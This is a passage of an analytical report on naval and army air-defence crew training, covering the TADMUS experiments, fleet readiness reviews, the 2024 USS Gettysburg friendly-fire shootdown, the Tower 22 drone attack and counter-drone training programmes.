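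Eight expert command teams then tried an early version of the display in a simulator study that focused on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team completed two scenarios with the display and two without it, in varying order. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not towards the end. They were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They exchanged less basic data by voice, probably because the screen already showed it.

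The comparison was fairly strong for such a small study because each team served as its own control. But the researchers could not tell which parts of the display helped, and their reported results did not include how often teams would have fired on a harmless aircraft. Officers thought the list of evidence would help prevent such mistakes, which is useful expert opinion but weaker evidence than a count of errors.

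Other TADMUS experiments tested training, mostly with teams of three or five. Johnston, Paris and Smith reported in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the training methods had improved performance under stress. In cross-training, for example, people learned what information their teammates needed, and communication improved.

The last experiment combined training with the new display. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reported on 96 naval officers in 16 teams of six. The officers had served almost ten years on average and had at least 48 hours of experience with the simulator. Eight teams received both the training and the display, and the other eight received neither. All then completed four 30-minute air defence scenarios.

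Officers in the training spent two and a half hours on a computer course about decision-making, half an hour learning to recognise good and bad teamwork, and two and a half hours in simulated battles. An instructor helped the team discuss its mistakes after the first battle, and the officer playing the captain led the discussion after the second.

Raters scored teamwork from recordings without knowing which teams had received the training. The trained teams did significantly better at exchanging information, communicating clearly and showing leadership. Their advantage in supporting one another was smaller and could have been due to chance.

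The researchers also wanted to know whether better performance had cost more mental effort. They converted performance and self-reported workload to standard scores, which measure how far a result lies from the average, and combined them:

E = (performance score − workload score) ÷ √2

A positive score means performance was high relative to workload. If a team performed one standard deviation above average and a member's workload was one below, that member scored (1 + 1) ÷ √2, or about 1.4. If performance and workload were equally high, the score was zero. The division by √2 comes from the geometry of plotting the two measures on a graph and does not affect which group scores higher.

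| | Training and new display | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Captain and tactical action officer | 0.20 | −0.32 |
| Other four team members | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Detecting and identifying aircraft | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Planning and carrying out a response | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Correct actions taken on time | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Correct actions taken late | 0.14 | −0.18 |

The two people with the new display scored better on this measure than their counterparts in the control teams. The other four, who had also taken the training, did not. This suggests that the display produced much of the gain in efficiency, while the training mainly improved teamwork.

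The difference was also concentrated in actions that were correct but late. Johnston and colleagues read this as a sign that trained teams were more deliberate. Deliberation might have helped on the Vincennes if it had led someone to check the altitude, but it would be dangerous when a real missile is seconds away.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers could not assign officers to the two conditions at random, and the trained teams took part for two days instead of one. The efficiency analysis also treated the two groups within each team as independent, although they shared a performance score, so it may overstate how certain the results are. The scenarios came straight after the training, so the experiment did not test how much the officers would remember months later at sea.

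### What reached the fleet

The full TADMUS training would have taken about 12½ hours. For the final experiment, the researchers cut it to 5½ hours to fit the time available at the Surface Warfare Officers School, where the Navy trains officers for its ships. They kept decision-making and teamwork but dropped stress management as a subject, although stress had been the reason for the programme.

The structured team discussion had the clearest route into the fleet, because a separate programme refined it for instructors on ships. Researchers also built a self-paced computer trainer that combined lessons on stress, teamwork and decisions and needed little time from instructors. The public record does not make clear how many crews used either, or whether they used them as the experiments had.

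In the research, officers had learned the ideas on a computer, then practised as a team with an instructor who made them examine their mistakes. This supports using computer lessons to prepare people for coached practice, but it does not show that the lessons can replace instructors.

### Computer courses and smaller crews

As the TADMUS programme ended, the Navy was looking for ways to run ships with fewer people. Phillips, Hixson and Ricci, in *A New Approach to Training in a Reduced Manning Environment*, put personnel at about 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a Navy ship. A smaller crew saves money throughout the ship's service, but each sailor has to know more, and fewer experienced people are on board to teach beginners.

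The Navy had recognised this connection. Its magazine Surface Warfare devoted an issue to training and presented a new vision for officers and enlisted sailors, based on several "ground truths" from past experience. One was that the Navy could not separate training from decisions about staffing and personnel.

In 2003 the Navy closed the classroom course that new surface officers took before joining their first ships, and sent them straight to sea to learn from computer-based courses. *Circles in Surface Warfare Training*, from the maritime security think tank CIMSEC, attributes the change to a wish to cut personnel costs, get officers to ships sooner and keep more of them in the service. The Navy also wanted to appear innovative while the Pentagon was promoting "transformation".

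CIMSEC judges the experiment a failure. The Navy gradually brought back classroom teaching and ended the computer-based method in 2012, when it introduced separate basic and advanced courses for junior officers. The method had lasted nine years, long enough to affect more than beginners. Officers who started without the school course later rose to more senior posts, and more of the people teaching newcomers on ships had missed the course themselves.

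The Navy also moved much of the training for enlisted technicians from classrooms and workshops to computers. Technicians keep an Aegis ship's radar working, so their training affects what the operators can see. They can learn a circuit diagram from a screen, but they get less practice finding faults in real equipment.

### The 2010 panel

Two fleet commanders asked Phillip Balisle, a retired vice admiral, to examine the readiness of surface ships. His Fleet Review Panel reported in February 2010 that readiness had fallen and that the Navy's efforts to save money were a main cause. The Navy had reduced crews, shortened training, moved much of it to computers and cut maintenance support ashore. The panel found that these decisions made one another's effects worse. Smaller crews needed more training and more maintenance support ashore, but they were getting less of both.

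The panel found that staffing, spare parts, training and performance were all declining for the Aegis radar, even though it had historically had better support than other equipment in the surface fleet. The panel reasoned that less favoured systems were probably in worse condition. Its evidence mainly concerned maintenance and the people who did it, and the panel did not test whether operators could identify an aircraft whose identity was in doubt.

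The Navy acted on part of this by putting some sailors back on ships and completing the return to classroom courses for new officers. The Army's Patriot branch made no comparable change to the length of its basic course. But the Navy's corrections took years, and it continued to ask a smaller fleet to meet a heavy demand for deployments.

GAO gave a more specific warning in 2015, when it found that cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had no dedicated training periods because the Navy kept them available for operations almost all the time. In May 2017, GAO reported that the Navy was basing crew sizes on outdated assumptions about workload. In a 2014 study, the Navy had found that sailors were on duty for about 108 hours a week, compared with a planning standard of about 80.

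### The two reviews of 2017

The destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, both Aegis ships based in Japan, collided with merchant vessels in June and August 2017, killing seventeen sailors. Failures in navigation and ship handling caused the collisions, which are therefore only indirect evidence about air defence training, but they do show what happened after the earlier warnings about time, staffing and basic skills.

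GAO told Congress that September that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired by June, up from 7 per cent two years earlier. Navy commanders therefore had a record of the problem, and they continued to send ships to sea after their certifications had expired.

Admiral Philip Davidson, head of US Fleet Forces Command, led the Navy's Comprehensive Review of the accidents. It found weaknesses in individual skills, in how watch teams worked together, and in how commanders in the western Pacific judged whether ships were ready. Risks had built up gradually until people no longer noticed them. The review made 58 recommendations, many about seamanship, navigation and fatigue.

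A second group, led by the businessman Michael Bayer and the retired admiral Gary Roughead, produced the Strategic Readiness Review for the Secretary of the Navy. It looked at decisions over about three decades and found that the Navy had come to treat departures from its own standards as normal, that responsibility for preparing ships was spread among many commands, and that the fleet's workload had grown faster than its resources. Roughead had been Chief of Naval Operations from 2007 to 2011, when Balisle's panel reported, so he knew the system well but was also helping to judge a period that included his own tenure.

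Davidson's review focused on problems that the fleet could correct through training, inspections and schedules. But according to the strategic review, those problems would return unless senior leaders matched the fleet's missions to its people and ships. The history since 2003 supports the strategic review, because restoring classroom courses did not give crews in Japan time to train.

### Audits since 2017

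After the collisions, the Navy lengthened ship-handling courses, built simulators and added more checks of junior officers' skills. Congress also passed laws on surface ship readiness. In 2019, GAO found that the Navy had greatly expanded ship-handling training but did not have adequate plans to evaluate whether it worked. The TADMUS researchers, by contrast, had compared trained teams with untrained ones.

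Staffing recovered less well. GAO reported in 2021 that surface ships had on average 15 per cent fewer enlisted sailors than they required in late 2020, up from 8 per cent four years earlier, before the collisions. In 2024, GAO reported that 63 per cent of ships' executive officers, who are second in command, found it moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs at sea with the sailors they had. These figures do not measure Aegis operators' decisions, but a short-handed crew has less time to practise together.

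Aegis training facilities have improved. U.S. Fleet Forces Command (2024) described a nine-week course at Norfolk in which tactical action officers fight complex simulated battles in a full combat information center trainer. The Aegis school has cut students' wait for training from nearly two years to less than two months, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. A 40-foot Aegis simulator can be moved between ports, and Naval Technology reported that watchstanders from two ships were the first to try it. One was USS Gettysburg, the cruiser involved in the 2024 shootdown.

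These facilities are more like the TADMUS simulator than the computer courses of 2003. The public descriptions cover the equipment and the length of courses, but not how often crews recognise a friendly or civilian aircraft that someone has mislabelled, or how well they retain that skill after the course.

### How the Navy's response compares with the Army's

The Navy was more open than the Army. Within seven weeks of the shootdown, the Defense Department completed and approved a detailed investigation, which it released with deletions. Outsiders can compare many of the crew's statements with the recorded data almost second by second. They can't do this for the Patriot shootdowns because the Army's report is classified.

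The Navy also tested its remedies more thoroughly than the Army did. It ran controlled experiments with experienced officers and published statistics. The Army's small trials of deliberate practice and of the cognitive skills trainer produced much weaker evidence. Navy researchers worked on the display and the training together. Hawley had asked the Army for both, but Patriot's design changes and its training proceeded separately.

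Neither the Navy nor the Army solved its shortage of training time. TADMUS researchers had to cut their course to fit the school's schedule. Hawley and colleagues listed training time, the pattern of job moves, poor training quality and soldiers' limited motivation to develop as air defence professionals as obstacles to better Patriot crews. The Navy later made its own shortage worse by sending new officers to sea without a school course and leaving fewer experienced sailors to teach them.

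The Navy closed the officers' course and reduced crews to save money across the whole fleet, without formally rejecting what it had learned from the Vincennes. The cuts affected other skills as well as air defence. A research programme could show how to train a team, but it gave nobody the power to protect the instructors, sailors and time this required.

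## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the region since 2023. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

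Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Navy opened three reviews: a command investigation of the incident, an assessment of the strike group and a study of safety lessons. The Navy released the command investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the 152-page report, which Air Force Times summarised. His investigators concluded that the shootdown was entirely avoidable.

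Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete an extensive modernisation that included its air defence equipment, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Its sailors had also trained and certified in the teamwork that investigators later found missing.

### Little practice with the carrier

Gettysburg left home on 23 September 2024 as the strike group's air and missile defence commander, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). The crew of a ship in that role has to know which friendly aircraft are flying and how they will return. Those plans are made largely on the carrier, so a cruiser's crew can drill alone for months without practising this part of the job.

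The group had planned to spend ten days sailing together in preparation, but a shortage of oilers, the ships that refuel others at sea, cut this to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that the group had no chance to find out that something did not work and try another way. Staff had to say "that's done, that's done, and move down the list". Hawley had seen the same fault in the Patriot unit that prepared for the PDB-6 test.

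The two ships then spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, or about 15 per cent. It entered the Red Sea on 18 December, four days after the carrier.

### The night of 21 to 22 December

The carrier launched its first strikes on Houthi targets at about 5 p.m. Greenwich time (8 p.m. in Yemen) on 21 December. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning them. The air wing's briefing on air defence went out without full approval from the air and missile defence commander, and some units never received it. Investigators found that members of the watch team in Gettysburg's combat information center did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

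About an hour after the launch, the Link 16 data network, which connects the ships and aircraft, went down for roughly three hours. The Houthis also retaliated sooner than the crews expected. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. It also made the original plan less reliable for knowing which aircraft were still in the air.

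Gettysburg had a poor picture of the airspace as the defending aircraft returned to the carrier. Its watch team was changing shift. Its helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the cruiser launched its missiles. An E-2D surveillance aircraft overhead had radar trouble, and Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was malfunctioning. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. Crew members on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they mistook the last jets, which appeared on their screens as "unknown", for cruise missiles.

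The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew saw a missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. About a minute later, the crew of a second jet, which had just taken fuel from the first, saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot accelerated and told the weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

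The strike group's staff had their first sign of trouble at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the same minute as the first launch, when their legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, and the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information.

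### Faults the watch team did not know about

Gettysburg had trouble with both of the systems that a Super Hornet uses to show automatically that it is friendly. The aircraft's transponder replies to IFF signals, and its Link 16 terminal broadcasts its position and identity. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Station HYPO's unofficial commentary on the incident, explains that the Link 16 messages reach every ship on the network without the aircrew having to speak.

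Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, told investigators that IFF replies on their screens were sometimes out of date. At other times, replies to Mode 5, the current encrypted signal, did not appear, or the system failed to match replies with the tracks it was sharing with other ships. Link 16 had been noticeably worse for weeks. Business Insider, which reviewed the report before its release, wrote that the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's main system for working with other units early in the deployment. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives an average of 11 identification failures a day, but does not identify which account the figure came from.

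Other ships had these problems too. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem existed "across the board" in the surface fleet. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but that is hard to reconcile with the radar and IFF faults listed in the same article.

The strike group left the IFF faults essentially unaddressed, and they were not properly reported up the chain of command. The watchstanders on duty during the launches did not know that IFF was failing. In a hypothetical case, 20 friendly aircraft and two enemy missiles are approaching a ship, and missiles never reply to IFF. If IFF is working, only the two missiles fail to reply, but if it is failing, some of the friendly aircraft could fail to reply too.

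| | IFF works well | IFF is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of friendly aircraft whose replies appear | 98 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Friendly aircraft showing no reply | 0.4 | 8 |
| Missiles showing no reply | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a track with no reply is a missile | 2 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 83 per cent | 2 ÷ 10 = 20 per cent |

A track with no IFF response looks the same on the screen whether IFF is working or faulty. An operator who believes it is working has good reason to suspect a missile, but one who knows it is faulty should think the track is probably friendly and look for other evidence, such as its speed, altitude or the plan for returning aircraft.

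Unlike the Vincennes crew, who had the right data, Gettysburg's crew had an incomplete picture that they believed was complete.

### Who could have caught the mistake

The investigators believed the people on duty could have prevented the shootdown. Watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required", according to a passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, but they failed to provide "forceful backup". This is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly, or stepping in, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, the investigators also found that people at several levels had relied too much on the ship's technology, a tendency known as automation bias.

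The legal officer's observation supports the investigators' view, because it shows that friendly symbols were visible somewhere in the strike group at the minute of the first launch, even to someone whose main job was not air defence. But the officer was on the strike group's staff, and the watch team on Gettysburg may not have had the same symbols in front of them. The symbols also may not have been visible any earlier.

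The investigators also thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. That is a lot to expect, because the admiral would have had about a minute between the two launches to learn of the first, recognise it as a mistake and get an order through to the cruiser. The lack of a cease-fire order for almost five minutes is harder to excuse.

Although these sailors had certified in forceful backup, the investigators called watchstander proficiency deficient, both on the ship and across the strike group. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at RAND, told Task & Purpose that the ship's watchstanders "were not adequately trained or proficient". Yet a senior Navy official said at the report's release that fleet commanders certify units to deploy only if they are manned, trained and equipped for the mission.

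A team can pass certification and still fail to correct one another's mistakes on the job if certification tests less than the job requires. Its members may correct one another readily in a scheduled exercise but fail to do so at the end of a long night, during a shift change, with a staff they hardly know. The investigators thought fatigue may have played a part. This kind of backup also seems hard to teach, since it was the one part of teamwork in which trained teams had no clear advantage in the last TADMUS experiment.

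### Training or equipment

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three causes of the shootdown: too little integrated training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so someone who read only that summary would not learn that the equipment had problems.

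There is a good case that faulty equipment was the main cause. If IFF had worked, the jets would probably have appeared as friendly, and the crew would not have had to rely on their own judgement to avoid firing. The crew had not written the faulty software and could not repair it at sea. They were also in real danger, since the Houthis had fired cruise missiles at the group that night and a captain who waited too long might have lost the ship.

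However, IFF and Link 16 had already been failing for weeks, and many sailors knew it. A crew in that situation can tell each new watch what is broken and require a second source of identification before anyone fires. Gettysburg's watch team did not get the kind of warning that helped people manage imperfect automation in the experiments by Wickens and colleagues.

The equipment created the error, and poor reporting and a lack of joint practice removed most of the chances to catch it. A watchstander who had just come on shift, believed that IFF was working and did not know the return plan could hardly have spotted the mistake from the screen alone, but the ship and the strike group as a whole could have. More individual schooling would have helped little, because the watchstander did not know that IFF was not working and was unfamiliar with the air wing's plans. Exercises with the carrier,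 including some in which IFF failed without notice, might have built the habit of asking about both.

This judgement depends on the investigators being right that there was enough time. They had the recorded data, but outsiders cannot check this finding from the public version.

### The captain, the fleet commander and the redactions

The investigators mostly blamed Gettysburg's captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. He had low situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. The investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the weak watch teams before that night.

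The public evidence does not show that the Navy removed Hodges over the shootdown. Air Force Times and TWZ both report that he was "relieved" in January 2025, but the Navy uses that word for ordinary handovers as well as dismissals. The official notice states that Captain John Lucas relieved him at a ceremony at sea on 30 January, when he had held command for almost two years. Navy officials told Military.com that the change was on schedule and took place under regular circumstances, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). By contrast, when the Truman collided with a merchant ship two weeks later, the Navy announced that it had dismissed the carrier's captain because of a loss of confidence.

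He may have faced consequences later. The Navy says it took "accountability actions" against those involved, but it has withheld their names and any punishments. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," a senior official told reporters.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff was more forthcoming about his own part. When he signed off on the report, he wrote that as fleet commander he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group from the state of its equipment and the proficiency of its crews. He thought an accurate assessment would have led people to question more and back one another up better.

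Senior officers rarely make such an admission, and a review of the captain alone would miss the problem it identifies. Sailors on the ship knew about the IFF faults, the people who planned the group sail knew it had lasted two days, and the ships' schedules showed how long they had been apart. Each of these risks might have been acceptable by itself, but nobody had assessed them together to decide whether Gettysburg was ready to command a carrier's air defence in combat. In his published remarks, Wikoff does not specify what he would have done with a better assessment, such as delaying the strikes or tightening the conditions for firing.

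The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released on the Truman's deployment. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions as well as names and punishments. An official said that key crew members had not carried out the steps that would have prevented the launches, but the published accounts do not identify those steps. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the crew skipped checks they had practised many times, which would be a failure of discipline or training, or checks that would have failed anyway with IFF in that state, which would be a failure of the procedure. After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy released enough data for readers to make this kind of distinction themselves.

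Some of the pilots' accounts became public through social media before the report did. The investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be acting to prevent a repeat or holding anyone accountable.

### What the Navy did afterwards

Between the shootdown and December 2025, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, slightly less than the roughly $60 million Business Insider gives as the price of the lost jet. The money also paid for fixes beyond IFF. More than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and a Navy official said crews had found several software problems that put them at risk.

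The same official said that the Navy had begun 15 training initiatives, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare. TWZ reports the number without describing the initiatives or any results. The count is hard to compare with a sum of money, because an initiative could be anything from a new lecture slide to a month of exercises with a carrier.

A software repair is also easier to verify than a change in training. Engineers can check whether a Mode 5 reply appears on the screen and stays attached to the right aircraft. To test training in a comparable way, the Navy could put watch teams through simulated battles in which IFF fails without an alert, and count how many teams notice the failure before firing at a friendly aircraft. The Navy neglected this kind of evaluation when it expanded ship-handling training after the 2017 collisions.

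The Navy also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure future training includes lessons from mishaps. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands so that they could change their policies and practices. The senior official who described the new office said he could not be fully confident that the Navy had dealt with everything that might go wrong. He also said 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled.

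The strike group lost eight days of joint practice because it lacked an oiler. Preventing another such loss would take more supply ships, a later departure or a decision to keep the cruiser with the carrier, rather than better software or a training centre. Those decisions belong to fleet commanders and the people who set their budgets. Gettysburg was at sea on another deployment, in the Caribbean, by 20 December 2025, according to the caption of the photograph *Capt. John Lucas, Commanding Officer Speaks to the Crew* (Licona, 2025). To help the crew on that deployment, any new training had to reach them within a year of the shootdown.

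## Counter-drone and allied air defence crews since 2024

Cheap drones have made air defence part of the job for many soldiers who are not air defenders. People who guard a base or fight in an infantry brigade may now have to operate a drone detector, a jammer or a shoulder-fired missile. The US military has bought much of this equipment in a hurry. Some of it is far less automated than Patriot or Aegis, so a crew's main difficulty may be too little help from the computer.

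### The attack on Tower 22

Tower 22 is a small American support base in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported for the Associated Press that the defenders may have confused the attack drone with an American one returning at the same time. Their sources, two anonymous officials, stressed that the account was preliminary.

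The Army's investigation found instead that the soldiers on watch had not mistaken the attacking drone for an American one. Stars and Stripes (2025) carried a Washington Post account of the report, which runs to more than 4,500 pages, over half of which the Army withheld. An American drone was landing, and the watch team and a powerful camera were following it, which probably distracted the soldiers. About four minutes before the explosion, an unknown object appeared on the radar screen, and nobody assessed it as a threat. The soldiers told investigators that they had not seen the attacking drone, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter.

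The crew at Tower 22 therefore needed a drill that made someone examine every unknown object, and a clear rule about who would do it, rather than better ways of telling two drones apart.

Investigators called the base's battle drills "inadequate" and found that its leaders had not put proper training in place. Soldiers in the operations center were confused about their roles. An enlisted leader ran the night shift instead of an officer, even though night was considered the most likely time for an attack, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". About 90 minutes before the strike, the base received a report that militias had discussed an attack on social media. The second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant", which left unclear what they should do if something appeared. The team was also worn out from 12-hour shifts.

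Training could probably have helped more here than in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The watch team had four minutes, and their most useful response would have been to order everyone to take cover. A mistaken order to take cover would disrupt people's sleep, whereas a mistaken Patriot launch can kill a pilot. People would eventually ignore the order if false alarms were frequent, but the investigators still judged the attack most likely preventable.

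The crew had poor equipment too. The radars did not classify objects as drones, and the base's only counter-drone weapons were electronic systems meant to disable a drone or push it off course. Four months earlier, Army Central, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East, had refused the base a system that could shoot drones down. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to train for deployment. Army Central also refused the base a better radar.

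Investigators criticised Tower 22's leaders for failing to "visualize risk", but their superiors had also underestimated the danger. The Army told one victim's family that four officers faced disciplinary action. The officers' names and punishments are not public, so it is unclear whether they included anyone who refused the equipment.

Afterwards the Army shortened the night shift to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and increased training. An Army official also said the attack had led the service to improve counter-drone training and education more widely, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taking Command And Control, Training, And Education Lessons*.

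### Air defence as a second job

In 2017 Army headquarters ordered more short-range air defence for combat units, and the air defence school began teaching soldiers from other specialties to fire the Stinger, a shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missile. Their units have struggled to keep them proficient, according to *Maneuver Short Range Air Defense in Brigade Combat Team Operations* (2025) by Major Julian Rodriguez, the senior air defence trainer at the National Training Center in California, where brigades fight mock battles.

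Rodriguez describes an exercise in which a brigade received about 24 portable missile systems, but its air defence plan did not include the soldiers who were to fire them. He could not tell whether those soldiers had trained and certified on the weapon, because the brigade had no central gunnery programme.

He saw similar trouble with counter-drone devices. The Army had issued several types to two divisions. Professional air defenders used them very well but were usually busy with their main weapon, a missile-carrying armoured vehicle. Other soldiers generally used the devices improperly because they had little training. Some units had also bought commercial systems, and each new type was one more thing to teach and certify.

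The Army's rules made this hard to fix. They required air defence commands to supervise Stinger gunnery, but a division without its own air defence battalion has no air defence commander, only staff officers with limited means to run such a programme. In September 2024 the Army centre that oversees the air defence school issued a counter-drone training package for units to use at their home bases. Rodriguez recommended starting with it but doubted that it would cover every device.

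His paper gives one officer's opinion, drawn largely from one exercise, and he acknowledges that other brigades may do better. Still, if air defenders can use the devices well, poor design is unlikely to be the only reason other soldiers struggle with them. Air defenders also have years of related experience, however, which an infantryman would not get from a short course on one device.

Realistic practice is scarce even at the U.S. Army's National Training Center. One set of counter-drone equipment available to visiting units is a mock-up that cannot detect or stop anything, according to the Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aerial Systems (C-UAS) Training and Implementation at the National Training Center*. Units can use it to practise placing the equipment and calling the right people, but operators cannot learn from it to tell a drone from a bird on the screen.

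### Why urgent purchases put training last

Planners of an ordinary weapons programme have years to work out what operators must learn, but an urgent programme skips much of that planning. The first equipment goes to troops in danger, which leaves little for training schools, and companies cannot finish an accurate simulator while the design is still changing. A 2012 study by Brooks and colleagues examined two urgent purchases for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, as well as Patriot.

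One was the Mine-Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle (MRAP), a heavily armoured truck that the Pentagon rushed to its forces in 2007 and 2008. Between November 2007 and June 2008, units reported about 60 MRAP accidents, more than half of them attributed to rollovers. Sixty per cent of the accounts of the most serious accidents cited a lack of training. The programme office had recognised the need for training early and produced driving simulators as fast as it could, but soldiers were already driving the vehicles. These figures do not show how many accidents better training would have prevented, since a tall, heavy truck can roll over even with a good driver.

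The other was the Husky Mounted Detection System, which soldiers use to find buried mines and bombs from a vehicle. Nobody began developing the training until a year after the system was deployed. Robust training took two years to develop and three years to become fully effective.

Buying equipment this way was defensible because roadside bombs were killing soldiers, and holding back armoured trucks until a simulator was ready might have led to more deaths than the rollovers did. That reasoning does not justify the lost year on the Husky, because work on the training could have started when the system deployed, or earlier, without delaying the equipment.

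Counter-drone training is also hard to keep current because drones and the devices for stopping them change quickly. By the time a course has matured for three years, units may be using different equipment. Patriot training fell behind upgrades to one system, whereas a brigade that buys its own drone detectors may have to start again with an unfamiliar product. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on skills that remain useful when the equipment changes, such as checking an unknown track, knowing who may give an order and deciding when to sound the alarm. Tower 22's crew lacked this training, and the Army could have taught much of it with the equipment already there.

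### What the counter-drone school provides

The main source of instruction is the Joint Counter-small Unmanned Aircraft Systems University at Fort Sill, alongside the air defence school. The university belongs to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Pentagon created in August 2025 to get counter-drone equipment to all the services faster. It develops and validates the curriculum, sends out mobile training teams and runs a course for people who plan base defence, according to the War Department's *JIATF 401 Expands Counter-Drone Training, Bolsters Homeland Defense*. In February 2026 its instructors went to Guam to train security forces there and help them fit drone detection into their daily routine.

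The school is moving away from teaching mainly individual operators. Its students will take advanced training and then teach their own units. This is a sensible way for one school to reach a very large force, and it moves instruction to the units, where crews can practise together, as Tower 22's crew needed to do.

How much of the school's training reaches other soldiers also depends on what happens to the new trainers afterwards. They may have other duties, and they will eventually move to new posts. Hawley and colleagues' warning that not everybody is a trainer applies here too. The War Department has given no results for soldiers taught by the school's graduates, so it is too early to know how much is lost when graduates pass the training on.

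The US air forces in Europe also run a counter-drone operator course, and in February 2026 they were studying whether to open it to more of the military, according to the U.S. Army's *Counter-drone training in Europe equips US forces for evolving threats*.

### What the auditors looked at

In September 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an audit of whether the services were giving troops the counter-drone training that regional commanders required before deployment. The pandemic interrupted the work, and the office ended it without findings in April 2022. By then the Pentagon had put the Army in charge of countering small drones, cut the number and types of systems in use and issued a strategy. The office thought these changes had overtaken the audit's purpose, as it explained in *Termination of the Audit of Pre-Deployment Training on Countering Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022).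 But none of them could show whether troops were arriving trained, which the audit would have tested. The attack on Tower 22 came 21 months after the audit ended, though completing the audit might not have prevented it.

The DoD Office of Inspector General has worked on other problems in 2026. Its January memorandum, *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), dealt with bases in the United States and its territories. Evaluators visited ten sites and found more than 20 policies and other documents, some of them contradictory. A large share of bases had no approval to operate counter-drone equipment. The office recommended a single consolidated policy and, according to the War Department, closed the recommendation five weeks later, on 24 February. But the recommendation to improve Patriot training stayed open for years. One headquarters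 can issue a policy, whereas better training requires instructors, equipment and time from many commands.

In April the inspector general announced a review of how well the services were following the task force's rules on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. In June the office changed the review's subject to whether the systems work together (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Reannouncement of the Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2026). Military counter-drone crews therefore share some of the Patriot crews' training problems, but reviewers have not yet publicly reported those problems over a long period, as they have for Patriot crews.

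The most specific findings about an operator involve a civilian agency, the US Secret Service. On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, after flying a drone near the site for more than eight minutes. The Secret Service did not detect the drone because its counter-drone system was not working. The Homeland Security inspector general found that the agency had sent one inexperienced operator, according to FedScoop's *Subpar Secret Service drone defense flagged in Trump assassination attempt report*. Other Secret Service teams had counter-drone courses, but Trump's protective division did not. Its operators were supposed to learn by shadowing experienced colleagues, but this one said he never had. He had received an informal 20-minute lesson that covered setting up the system but not dealing with faults.

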